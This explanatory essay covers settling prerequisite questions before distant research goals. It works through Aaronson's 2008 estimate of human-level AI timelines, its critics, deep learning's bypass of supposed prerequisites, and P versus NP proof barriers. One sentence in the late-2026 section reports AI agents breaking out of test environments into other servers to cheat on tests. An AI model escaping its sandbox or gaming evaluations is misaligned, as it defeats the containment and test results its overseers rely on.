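# Settling prerequisite questions before attempting a distant research goal

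## What it means to settle the easier questions first

Research planning means deciding which open questions to work on, in what order, and when. It is hardest when nobody knows how to reach the final goal and smaller open questions seem to stand in the way. Two much-debated examples of such goals come from computing. Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though writers define the exact threshold differently. Whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

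A common piece of advice for such cases is to work on the smaller questions and leave the big one alone for now. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, gave this advice about human-level AI, and doubted that anyone could usefully estimate how far away it was. Hilbert (1900) had given similar advice in *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. He suspected that when mathematicians search for an answer in vain, it is usually because they have not yet solved some easier problem. His remedy was to find those easier problems and solve them as perfectly as possible. But a question can be easier than the goal, and plainly related to it, without needing to be answered first.

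### Five terms and a box of letters

Suppose a family finds a box of letters that a great-grandmother wrote in an old German handwriting no living relative can read. Their *main goal* is to know what she wrote, which is the distant result that all the work is for.

A *prerequisite question* is one that people must answer to reach the main goal, whichever route they take. For the family, one such question is whether any record of her words survives. If damp has washed out the ink and nobody made a copy, no amount of skill will help. How to read the script looks like another prerequisite question.

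A *stepping stone* is an easier related question whose answer may help people reach the main goal but isn't necessary. The letters include a recipe for plum cake, and the family can guess most of the ingredients. Working out the recipe teaches them the shapes of a dozen letters of the alphabet. It's a good way to begin, but they could have learned those shapes just as well from a printed table.

Then a cousin brings a tape on which the great-grandmother reads all the letters aloud in English for her grandchildren. The family hears them all in one evening without anyone having learned the script. This is a *bypass*, because they have reached the main goal without answering a question that they took for a prerequisite.

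*Standalone value* is what the answer to a smaller question is worth if nobody ever reaches the main goal. Suppose there was no tape, and an uncle spent a winter learning the script, only to find the letters too damp to read. He can still read the parish registers and the deeds to the old farm. The dozen letter shapes from the plum cake have very little standalone value.

"Prerequisite" is the term here that needs care, because calling something a prerequisite is a claim about every route, including routes nobody has thought of. Every route the family knew ran through the script. That was some evidence that the script was a prerequisite, but a single tape was enough to show otherwise. Calling something a stepping stone is a much weaker claim, since it only has to be useful.

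The difference between a true prerequisite and a stepping stone also affects time estimates. A true prerequisite sets a minimum, since people can't reach the main goal before they answer its slowest prerequisite. It doesn't set a maximum, because they may answer every prerequisite on their list and find more work to do. The uncle, for example, might master the script and then discover that she wrote half the letters in a private code. If the supposed prerequisite was only a stepping stone, it doesn't set a minimum either.

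A problem's standalone value is hard to judge in advance, and Hilbert thought it often impossible, because that value depends on what science eventually gains from the problem. His best example was Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. While trying to prove it, Ernst Kummer introduced what he called ideal numbers. By 1900 a generalisation of his work was central to number theory, though Fermat's claim was still open.

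### Three decisions that people run together

Someone who says "settle the easier questions first" may be answering one of several questions. One is what to work on next, which means comparing the tasks now within reach. A person can often do this without estimating when the main goal will be reached. The family can choose between practising on the recipe and telephoning cousins by asking what each would require and what it might bring. Planners have rules for such choices, some of which weigh the chance that a task fails against its cost.

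Deciding when to give up depends instead on whether anyone can reach the goal at all and how much work remains. The clearest reason to stop is a proof that the goal is impossible. Hilbert's examples include squaring the circle and solving equations of the fifth degree by radicals. Mathematicians settled these old problems by proving that no solution of the desired kind exists. Even an impossible goal may lead to a discovery, as in Hilbert's example of the perpetual-motion machine. After long failing to build one, people asked how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible, and that question led to the law of conservation of energy.

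Proofs of that kind are rare outside mathematics and physics, and without one it is hard to tell a slow search from one that will fail. In *True Science*, published in the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz recalled that he needed 22 years to solve the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A strict manager might well have stopped him in year ten. Perutz's success doesn't show that stopping him would have been foolish, since we seldom hear from people who spend 22 years on a problem and fail.

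A separate question is when to start at all, which depends on how much easier the work will become if one waits and what one loses in the meantime. The immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar learned this as a graduate student at Oxford, according to the London Review of Books' review of his autobiography, *Memoir of a Thinking Radish*. He had read the papers of Paul Weiss, who transplanted salamander legs from back to front and left to right and found that the limbs still moved as they had in their original positions. Medawar urged his professor, Goodrich, to drop everything for what might be the most important phenomenon in biology. Goodrich told him to bring the paper back in twenty years, when zoologists might be able to deal with it. Medawar took from this the idea of "unripe time", and used to say that a gifted scientist is one step ahead of the field, not twenty.

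Goodrich's answer was about starting. He did not deny that the phenomenon mattered or tell Medawar what to do next. The opposite confusion is also possible, since a researcher may have excellent reasons for taking up a small question next without having shown whether the large one can wait.

### Two ways to misjudge the time

Whether a prerequisite question can wait depends on an estimate of when somebody will reach the main goal. That estimate can be too early or too late, and the two errors do different kinds of damage.

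The goal may be nearer than people think, and then their preparations will come too late. If the cousin's tape contains a claim to the farm that lapses in March, a family that expected to spend three years on the script will have no lawyer and no papers ready. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said that technology usually looks like this from the inside. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy seemed fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still seemed so when they were five years away. He gave no evidence there for this history, but the idea is reasonable, because a task feels hard when people don't know how to do it, and that feeling may not fade as the date comes closer.

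Or the goal may be further off than people think, and their plans will be out of date before anyone can use them. The family books a hall for a public reading in June and prints the programme, but is still trying to read the handwriting the following winter. In research, the loss can be greater than a deposit, because the plan depends on an understanding of the goal that later knowledge may change. Aaronson also pointed out that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

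The same estimate can carry both risks. Suppose preparation for a result takes eight years, and the best available timeline gives a 20% chance that the result arrives within eight years and a 50% chance that it takes more than twenty-five. Someone who begins today has a 20% chance of finishing late and a 50% chance of still waiting in twenty-five years, with a plan made for conditions that no longer hold. A planner who reduces this timeline to "about twenty-five years" loses the 20% chance of an early result, so a spread of probabilities over dates is more useful than a single year.

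### What Polya, Medawar and Hamming advised

In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Polya suggests that people who are stuck on a problem try an "auxiliary problem", one they consider only because it may help with the original. Either its result or its method can help. For example, to find the diagonal of a box from one corner to the opposite one, he suggests looking first at the diagonal of a flat rectangle. If the edges of the box are 3, 4 and 12, the Pythagorean theorem gives 5 for the diagonal of the floor, because 9 + 16 = 25. Applying the theorem again to that 5 and the height of 12 gives 13 for the diagonal of the box, because 25 + 144 = 169, so this solution uses both the result and the method from the rectangle.

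Polya calls a less ambitious problem of this sort a stepping stone. The name fits the definition above, because anyone who knows the formula for distance in three dimensions can get 13 without considering the floor. He also acknowledges that time spent on the auxiliary problem is taken from the original, and may be lost if the auxiliary problem fails.

Polya's advice circulates in two versions. A classroom summary of the second edition (1957) tells a person who is stuck to look for an easier problem "you can solve", while the mathematician John Conway, in his foreword to a later printing, has Polya recommending "an easier problem you can't solve". Conway's wording may be a slip, but it better describes a prerequisite question. Working on a problem one can already solve helps with courage and technique, but a prerequisite question would have to be an easier problem that lies just beyond what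 one knows.

Polya also describes a counterexample to starting small. The first four cubes, 1 + 8 + 27 + 64, add up to 100, which is 10². Other short sums of this kind are also squares, so one might try to prove that the sum of the first n cubes is always a square. The natural method is to show that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, but this fails because knowing only that the sum so far is *some* square isn't enough to show that adding (n + 1)³ gives another square.

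A stronger claim specifies which square the sum of the first n cubes equals: (1 + 2 + … + n)², or [n(n + 1)/2]². The step from n to n + 1 then takes a line of algebra, since [(n + 1)(n + 2)/2]² exceeds [n(n + 1)/2]² by exactly (n + 1)³. This makes the stronger theorem easier to prove than the weaker one, which says only that the sum is a square. Polya calls this the inventor's paradox, and limits it to plans that rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on mere pretension. Hilbert had already observed that a problem can often be solved once one finds the more general standpoint, but he thought that working on special, simpler cases probably mattered more.

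Polya assumes that his reader already has a problem, while Medawar advises on which problem to choose. Medawar called science "the art of the soluble" in a passage that Taylor (1991) quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*. In the same passage, he wrote that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve" and that nobody earns admiration for failing at a problem beyond his competence. People tend to remember that the problem should be solvable, but Medawar also required it to be important. He insisted on this elsewhere, in a passage that Chemistry World reprints in *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough*, where he said that anyone who wants to make important discoveries has to study important problems.

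Medawar's own career fits the rule rather loosely. According to the London Review of Books, a researcher on cattle twins named Hugh Donald wanted a sure way to tell identical pairs from fraternal ones. Medawar assured him that it would be easy to do by exchanging skin grafts between twins, because identical twins would keep the grafts and fraternal twins would shed them in a week or two. When Medawar and his colleague Rupert Billingham did the experiment, all the twins kept their grafts, even pairs of different sexes. They concluded that this happened because cattle twins often share a placenta and so exchange blood before birth. The two men then made mice tolerate foreign tissue, at a time when people were beginning to believe that transplants between unrelated humans would never work. The twin question had looked soluble, but its value on its own was modest, and nobody had chosen it as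 a step toward transplantation.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, went further in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He argued that a problem is important only if one has a reasonable attack on it, however great the benefits of solving it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have made anyone at Bell Labs rich and famous, but nobody there worked on them because nobody knew how to approach them. In Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), the evolutionary biologist George Williams drew a similar conclusion from Medawar's phrase, writing that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important.

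Medawar's view is slightly different. In the passage Taylor quotes, he says that some of the *most important* problems of biology are not yet on the research agenda, so he thinks a problem can be both important and out of reach. The disagreement is partly about the word "important", but it affects which problems researchers keep in mind. A researcher who calls an unreachable goal unimportant has little reason to ask what stands in its way. Hamming guarded against this in practice, because he also said that great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty problems they are still looking for a way to attack, and drop everything else when they find one.

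Polya differs more from Medawar and Hamming than they do from each other. He would let someone spend an afternoon on an unimportant problem, such as finding the diagonal of a floor, if it might help with the real one. By Medawar's standard, such a problem is worth a scientist's time only if we count its contribution to something larger. Medawar and Hamming also ask the scientist to judge whether a problem is soluble before beginning, while Polya treats solubility as something one can change by varying the problem, shrinking it, or, as with the cubes, enlarging it.

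All of them were advising people whose problems could wait. The sum of the first n cubes doesn't change over time, and Goodrich's twenty years did no harm to Weiss's salamanders. Someone who puts off such a problem may lose the credit for solving it, but she doesn't need to have anything ready when somebody else succeeds.

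## Aaronson's argument about human-level AI, and what happened next

Human-level AI would affect even people who chose to work on something else, so putting off work on it is riskier than putting off work on a theorem. Aaronson nevertheless treated the two alike in *The Singularity Is Far*. He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson thought the laws of physics allowed this, but he gave five reasons for spending his own time on other things and called the first the most important.

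### The argument step by step

That first reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. He didn't spend his life on P versus NP, its most famous open problem, because nobody could yet answer vastly easier questions that came before it. Applied to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how to build human-level AI.
2. Nobody knows the answers to some much easier questions either.
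3. Researchers probably have to answer those questions before they have any chance of building human-level AI.
4. So researchers should work on the easier questions now.

The second reason concerns the goal itself:

5. The further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
6. Human-level AI is very far off.
7. So people who worry about it or plan for it now are probably wasting their effort.

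Step 4 is a conclusion about what to work on, and step 6 is a claim about how far away human-level AI is. The second reason depends on step 6, but Aaronson gave his estimate only later in the post, under his fifth reason, his own experience of AI research. At twelve he had tried to write a program that would pass for human in conversation, and got stuck on making it understand the questions. At Cornell he had programmed robots to play football, and learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. He came away thinking that the field was making exciting progress but had a long way to go before it repeated a billion years of evolution. If forced to guess, he would say "many more centuries or millennia".

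The first reason, that open questions must be answered before human-level AI, isn't enough to support a guess of centuries. Suppose there are three such questions, which would take 5, 10 and 20 years to answer. If separate groups work on them at the same time, they will have all the answers in 20 years. If each answer depends on the one before, they will need 35. To justify a guess of centuries, someone would have to know that at least one question will take that long, or that a very long series of questions must be answered one after another.

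Aaronson had also given a reason to think that nobody could know this. Looking back at famous theorems, he wrote that even the greatest climbers could not see far enough through the fog to say anything very useful about the distance to the top. That is a good reason not to give an estimate, but it doesn't support centuries any more than decades.

Step 3 is also weaker for AI than for mathematics. Mathematicians can't finish a proof that P differs from NP without justifying every step, but engineers might build a working machine by trial and error and learn why it works only later, or never.

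Step 4 can still hold despite all this, since a researcher can choose her next question without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Aaronson's third reason, comparative advantage, didn't depend on the date either. He argued that others had less need to think about the subject because a few people already were. But the decision whether to prepare does depend on how far away human-level AI is.

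### The replies of 2008

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could predict when a research breakthrough would come. He didn't even think that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would help anyone predict AI. But he objected that Aaronson had treated this ignorance as evidence that AI was far off. He wrote that we know what it takes to build a star from hydrogen, so we know that a clever shortcut is unlikely. Nobody understood AI that well, so people could easily mistake their feeling that it was hard for evidence about when it would arrive.

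Aaronson answered that he had offered only the sort of probabilistic guess that anyone would have, and had claimed no positive knowledge. He also disputed Yudkowsky's history of atomic energy, arguing that physicists in the 1930s quickly understood that a bomb was possible but would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, who had just read a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, replied that as late as 1939 most physicists had thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible.

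Aaronson suspected that most of the disagreement lay in Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key", because he didn't think AI had a single key. He compared it to cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys that open doors with more little keys behind them. A single key could be found next year without warning, but finding a million would take time, and people could see the progress.

But we can't infer millennia from a million keys without knowing how fast people find them. If researchers start by finding a thousand a year, they will need a thousand years at a constant rate, or about 61 years if the number they find each year doubles every decade. One discovery might also open many doors at once, and since there are more keys behind the doors, nobody knows the total. Aaronson's picture was a fair reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive the following year, but it didn't support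 his guess.

Vassar raised a different problem. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He also thought the guess came close to contradicting Aaronson's second reason, since a goal that distant would probably change before anyone reached it. Aaronson responded by adding a phrase to the post about the "obvious potential for black swans", meaning surprises that would change the terms of the question. He explained that his estimate assumed no such surprise would occur, which he called far from a safe assumption. With that condition, the guess is no longer much help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

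A commenter named William Newman tried to estimate the date from the size of the task. He guessed from the number of genes that shape a baby's brain that a machine able to learn as well as a baby would be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. Working designs for systems of that kind had followed affordable hardware by about a decade. He expected hardware comparable to the brain within ten years, so his estimate for such a machine was around 2028. Both inputs were rough, and the number of genes may be a poor measure of how hard a brain is to design. But Newman gave figures that others could check, which Aaronson had not done for his own guess.

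Aaronson then asked how anyone could know how to prepare for something many centuries off, or whether the preparations would do more harm than good. Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody could be sure it was centuries off, and that there might be no chance to correct a mistake in shaping a powerful AI. When Aaronson said he doubted that thinking about it "at such an early stage" would help, Nesov answered that nobody knew it was an early stage. This was a good objection to the word "early", but it didn't show that anyone in 2008 could have done useful work on the problem. Aaronson's doubt about that didn't depend entirely on his guess about the date.

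The economist Robin Hanson, in *Aaronson on Singularity*, conceded more than the other critics. He agreed that writing an AI by hand looked very hard and far off, and even that Aaronson shouldn't be building one. He expected AI to come through whole-brain emulation instead, probably within about half a century. He argued that people weren't choosing when this would happen, and that the aim was to avoid being caught unprepared. He thought plenty of people were already trying to bring it about, but that plans about poverty, population or the environment left it out. He also thought that study could reduce much of the ignorance Aaronson described.

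Hanson's point separates producing a result from preparing for it, which steps 1 to 7 treat as the same task. Producing a result requires an answer to every true prerequisite, but people can prepare for it with only some idea of what it would do. A coastal town can build a sea wall without knowing how to make a storm. The separation is less clean for AI because some preparations depend on how the machine works, though questions about wages or population depend on it much less.

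### "My uncertainty is in the exponent"

In a video conversation recorded in 2009, Yudkowsky pressed Aaronson to say how many years away human-level AI was. Aaronson said that a few thousand years seemed reasonable, citing how little progress AI research had made in fifty years. He recalled that in the 1960s people had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later released a transcript of the conversation, which MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) credits to three volunteers.

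Yudkowsky pointed out that Aaronson's estimate of "a few thousand years" implied that several times as much progress remained as science had made since Galileo, and that nobody knows what a thousand years of science can do because science hasn't existed that long. Aaronson explained that he meant his uncertainty was in the exponent, so the answer might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky replied that if Aaronson meant that literally, he should expect AI to take about as long again as it had already taken. The calculation behind this rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the project. If the work has gone on for *t* years, the chance that it needs more than *r* further years is *t*/(*t* + *r*). Counting from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, *t* was 53 in 2009. The rule therefore gives a 50% chance of success within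 another 53 years and a 5% chance that the work needs more than a thousand further years.

The rule is crude, and Yudkowsky himself mentioned its main defect. If AI took another fifty years, someone following the rule would still be predicting another century two days before AI arrived. Aaronson said he meant that he couldn't choose between something like 10³ and 10⁴ years, not that he literally spread his belief evenly over all possible exponents, which nobody can do.

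Those limits were oddly narrow for someone who claimed to be so uncertain, because they left out 10¹ years. Aaronson was fairly sure that AI would take centuries, though he was unsure how many. Someone who spread belief evenly over the exponents from ten years to ten thousand would put a third of it between ten years and a hundred.

Yudkowsky then suggested that building intelligence felt very hard to Aaronson, and that he had picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive rather than estimating the time. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson said. He added that he had given a number because he liked to play games.

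Aaronson also expected warning signs before human-level AI arrived. In his experience, technology came from a broad effort, and he thought people would first see AI at the level of an ant, then a frog. Yudkowsky said AI had already passed the ant and was heading for the frog. "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" Aaronson asked. The question was fair but difficult for his own view, because people can't act on a warning they don't know how to recognise.

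A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked what human intelligence could do that computers probably wouldn't do within twenty years. Aaronson replied, in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, "Write your comment." Chatbots could write such comments well before the twenty years were up.

### Aaronson changes his mind

Deep learning proved him wrong. In deep learning, a computer adjusts the connections in a large network of simple units until the network's output fits a set of examples. To make a language model, engineers train such a network on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose on almost any subject.

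Two years later, Aaronson debated the importance of such systems with the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson and Pinker, 2022). When a reader asked about the old interview in the comments, Aaronson wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known the claim, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers had as much processing power as a brain, but had thought it one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He was sure researchers would also need to discover what to do with that power, which might take centuries or millennia. By 2022 he thought the claim contained more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000, though new ideas about how to build the networks had mattered too.

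Aaronson still couldn't think of an argument that should have persuaded him in 2009. That seems too generous to his earlier self. Nobody could have shown him then that AI was close, but Yudkowsky had already given him a sound argument against being confident that it was far off.

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson defended himself at more length after people on Twitter mocked the 2009 interview. He wrote that Yudkowsky and most AI experts hadn't foreseen the route either. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a revolutionary key, but instead companies made neural networks bigger. Kurzweil had come closest, in Aaronson's view, but had made so many absurdly precise predictions that it was hard to believe his method was sound. Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that someone should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he had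 assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying. Once he saw the evidence, he quickly changed his mind and took a job at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

This is a good defence against the charge that Aaronson should have predicted deep learning, but a weaker one of "a few thousand years". Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that Aaronson's range of dates was too narrow, and that holds whether AI comes from one brilliant idea or from bigger computers. The experts' failure shows how hard the date was to predict, which is a reason for a wider range.

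Aaronson accepted much of this. When he said that AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, he had thought he was being radically uncertain. He now thought his mistake was to demand proof from people who said the world would change dramatically, but not from people who said it wouldn't. He compared this to the way most of the world treated COVID in early 2020. He concluded that ignorance must never become an excuse for assuming, in practice, that everything will stay about the same.

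Aaronson's lesson corrects step 6 of his argument and leaves step 4 unchanged. He no longer believed that human-level AI was safely distant, but he hadn't concluded that people should ignore smaller questions. Those questions had also turned out differently than he expected.

### What researchers managed without

Strictly, a prerequisite question has been bypassed only once people reach the main goal without settling it, and whether they have reached human-level AI is still disputed. But deep learning has already advanced AI a long way without first settling several questions that seemed to be prerequisites.

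One such question was why machines can learn at all. Aaronson wrote in a 2023 post that nobody understood deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which model size, and that progress had been almost entirely empirical. Misha Belkin commented under the post that researchers around 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested this kind of progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Someone who had insisted on settling the theory first would have spent years on it and, if Belkin is right, might then have advised against building the systems that later worked.

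Researchers also built GPT-3 without knowing how people learn, and made up for this by training it on more words than any child could hear. Pinker noted that it had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. He took this as evidence that the human mind doesn't work like GPT-3, and he was probably right. But he also said that a machine can match a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

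Engineers also had no agreed definition of intelligence. Pinker thought the idea of general intelligence was meaningless, and Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of it. The engineers trained their models to predict text, a task that is easy to define and score, without settling what intelligence is.

Pinker still doubted that one kind of system could learn to do everything. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, also from 2022, he used driving as his example. Driving has a simple goal and few controls, and companies had spent huge sums on it, yet he thought machines might still be decades away from driving better than people. The successes so far had come from engineering aimed specifically at driving. He invited the reader to multiply that difficulty by all the other things people do.

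Aaronson answered with an analogy to the general-purpose computer. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have made the same objection to a single machine for sending messages, playing music, keeping accounts and simulating physics. Each task looks like a separate project, and the sceptic would have been right to warn that much work lay ahead, but the designers didn't need a separate machine for each task. Language models gave Aaronson's side some support, since one training method produced systems that could translate, write programs and answer legal questions. Driving supports Pinker, because companies had to work on it directly.

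Processing power looks more like a prerequisite than anything researchers skipped. Aaronson had dismissed it because it seemed too crude to be the hard part. In 2008 he had good reason to think that something had to come before human-level AI, but he and most of his colleagues were wrong about what it was.

### Chess and the first-step fallacy

Aaronson had taken ignorance about human-level AI as a sign that it was far off, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned against the opposite error of taking a success as a sign that it was near. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Melanie Mitchell explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the mistake is to imagine a continuous path to AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying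 that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

The monkey does get several metres closer to the moon by climbing the tree, but it can't climb past the top, however fast or determined it is. Whether a step counts as progress therefore depends on whether the method can keep working.

Chess is a good test because programmers worked on it from the earliest days of AI. In his paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus saw signs of stagnation in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). This judgement was premature for chess, since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People hailed the win as the first step of an AI revolution.

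Deep Blue played mainly by searching. A program of this type examines each legal move, each possible reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth by rules its programmers have tuned for chess, then picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. If a player has about 30 choices at each turn, looking one turn further means examining about 30 times as many positions, unless the program can discard bad lines early. In the 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky said that faster hardware alone would let Deep Blue look only a turn or two further ahead.

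Very little of this carries over to other tasks. The scoring rules are about kings and pawns, and few problems outside games come with a complete list of legal moves. The programmer Bram Cohen, commenting on Aaronson's 2009 post, described chess programs as collections of extremely specific techniques that an expert had tuned by hand. By the definitions used here, chess wasn't a prerequisite for fluent conversation, because language models learned to converse without using Deep Blue's search. It was a small stepping stone. People had expected more because humans who play chess brilliantly are usually good at other things, and they assumed a machine would have to be as well.

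But solving the same small problem in a different way can teach researchers more. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. The same method also worked for Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess, which made AlphaZero better evidence of general progress than Deep Blue's victory.

The first-step fallacy is an error in reasoning, so identifying it doesn't show that a particular step won't lead to further progress. Mitchell's list of supposed first steps includes Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. People were wrong to infer from any of these that human-level AI was close. But researchers soon used GPT-3's basic method to build much stronger systems, while nothing comparable came from Deep Blue. The way to tell them apart was to scale up the method and see whether it kept improving.

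A method's continued improvement doesn't show how much work is left. In *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?*, Bill Benzon (2022) answered Aaronson's admission with the analogy of 10,000 Christmas lights on a single circuit, which come on only when every bulb works. In his example, researchers had replaced 2,037 bad bulbs between 1956 and the start of work on GPT-3, and GPT-3 accounted for another 100. Nobody knew how many of the others were bad. Some people seemed to think that a couple of hundred were left, most of them to do with making models larger, but the number could as easily be 5,000, and Benzon asked what justified the lower estimate beyond wishful thinking.

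Aaronson's analogy shows why a burst of success is weak evidence about how much work remains. It also assumes that every bulb is a prerequisite, but an electrician can run a wire around a dead bulb. Deep learning had just bypassed several problems that experts thought they needed to solve first.

### AI systems in late 2026

The clearest recent gains are in mathematics. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that GPT-5 could help him get unstuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write the whole research paper. In August 2026 he reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He thought this was pretty clearly the last year of research in those fields as people had known it. Two commenters objected that the result he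 found most exciting relied on known techniques, though one added that an AI doing it would have been science fiction a year before. Several systems also earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), which lists another of its targets for AI as clearly unmet. Aaronson also wrote that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other servers, though so far only to cheat on the tests. Not everyone accepts that this amounts to human-level AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), from January, holds that AI agents still can't match people in the breadth of problems they can solve. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and in June he gave it only an even chance of arriving by 2034. He thinks AI is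 already smart enough in the sense that it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it still gets confused, makes things up, has little grasp of its own situation and is poor at acting on its own initiative.

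## Famous problems in mathematics: did the easier questions come first?

Aaronson drew his rule from mathematics, which is a good place to test it because a finished proof shows which earlier results it relies on. His examples in *The Singularity Is Far* were P versus NP, which is still unsolved, and Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, which have now been proved. Each proof left much of the earlier work on easier cases unused.

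### P versus NP, and an easier question

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). If someone supplies 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check them. Finding the names is much harder, because even 100 people can form about 17 trillion different groups of ten, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

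P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the set of problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of time limit. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem doesn't need the evidence. The question is whether NP also contains problems that are not in P. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer and still lists the problem as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

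A third set, PSPACE, contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, however long the computer takes. It includes all of NP, since a computer can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory for each attempt.

If P differs from NP, then some problem in NP lies outside P. That problem is also in PSPACE, so P differs from PSPACE too. The PSPACE statement therefore can't be harder to prove, yet as far as published results show, nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Between the two lies the question of whether computers can quickly *count* the solutions to a problem in NP, which Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) is also open. A proof that P differs from NP would settle that question as well.

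Settling whether P differs from PSPACE isn't strictly a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, although it looks like the kind of easier question Aaronson meant, one that "has to be answered anyway". A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, so nobody would need to show that first. A proof that P *equals* NP might not settle the easier question at all, because P could still differ from PSPACE.

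The P versus PSPACE question is still a good test of methods. Any method that can separate P from NP must also separate P from PSPACE, so a researcher whose idea fails to do the second can stop trying to use it for the first. This is a good reason to try the easier question early, but a weaker one than Aaronson gave.

### Three theorems about what won't work

Complexity theorists know unusually well why they are stuck on P versus NP, because they have proved that three kinds of argument can't settle it.

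The oldest barrier is relativization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a box that instantly answers one chosen kind of question. Many arguments in the field consider only what a program outputs, so they work equally well with any box attached. But Baker, Gill and Solovay found one box that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ. An argument that worked with every box would have to give both answers. Gasarch (2026) concludes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that these "relativizing" techniques do not suffice. The box that makes P equal NP can be one that solves the hardest problems in PSPACE, which makes P equal PSPACE too, so the same techniques cannot prove the easier claim that P and PSPACE differ.

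Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural-proofs barrier in the 1990s. An obvious plan for showing that a problem is too hard for small circuits, which are small networks of simple logic gates, is to find a property that no small circuit's behaviour has and show that the problem has it. In the proofs found by then, most random functions also had the property, and a computer could test for it fairly quickly. They pointed out that such a test would distinguish truly random behaviour from behaviour that a small circuit only makes look random. Much of modern cryptography assumes that nobody can do this. If that assumption is right, the plan can't succeed with a property of this kind.

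The third barrier is partly Aaronson's own work. By 1990 researchers had got past relativization by rewriting a logical formula as a polynomial, with multiplication standing for "and", and evaluating it at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008, the year of his post about the singularity, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique wasn't enough to settle P versus NP. They let computers consult a polynomial version of the box as well as the box itself. The known results that used the technique still held, but whether P equaled NP still depended on the box. They named this barrier algebrization.

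These theorems rule out some methods of proof for P versus NP, but they don't show that it is unprovable. Any successful proof must therefore have certain features, such as at least one step that fails when the computers are given a particular oracle, a black box that instantly answers a certain type of question. This requirement is about as close as the field comes to a known prerequisite, but it is a feature of the proof itself rather than a smaller question that could be settled first.

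### Fermat's Last Theorem

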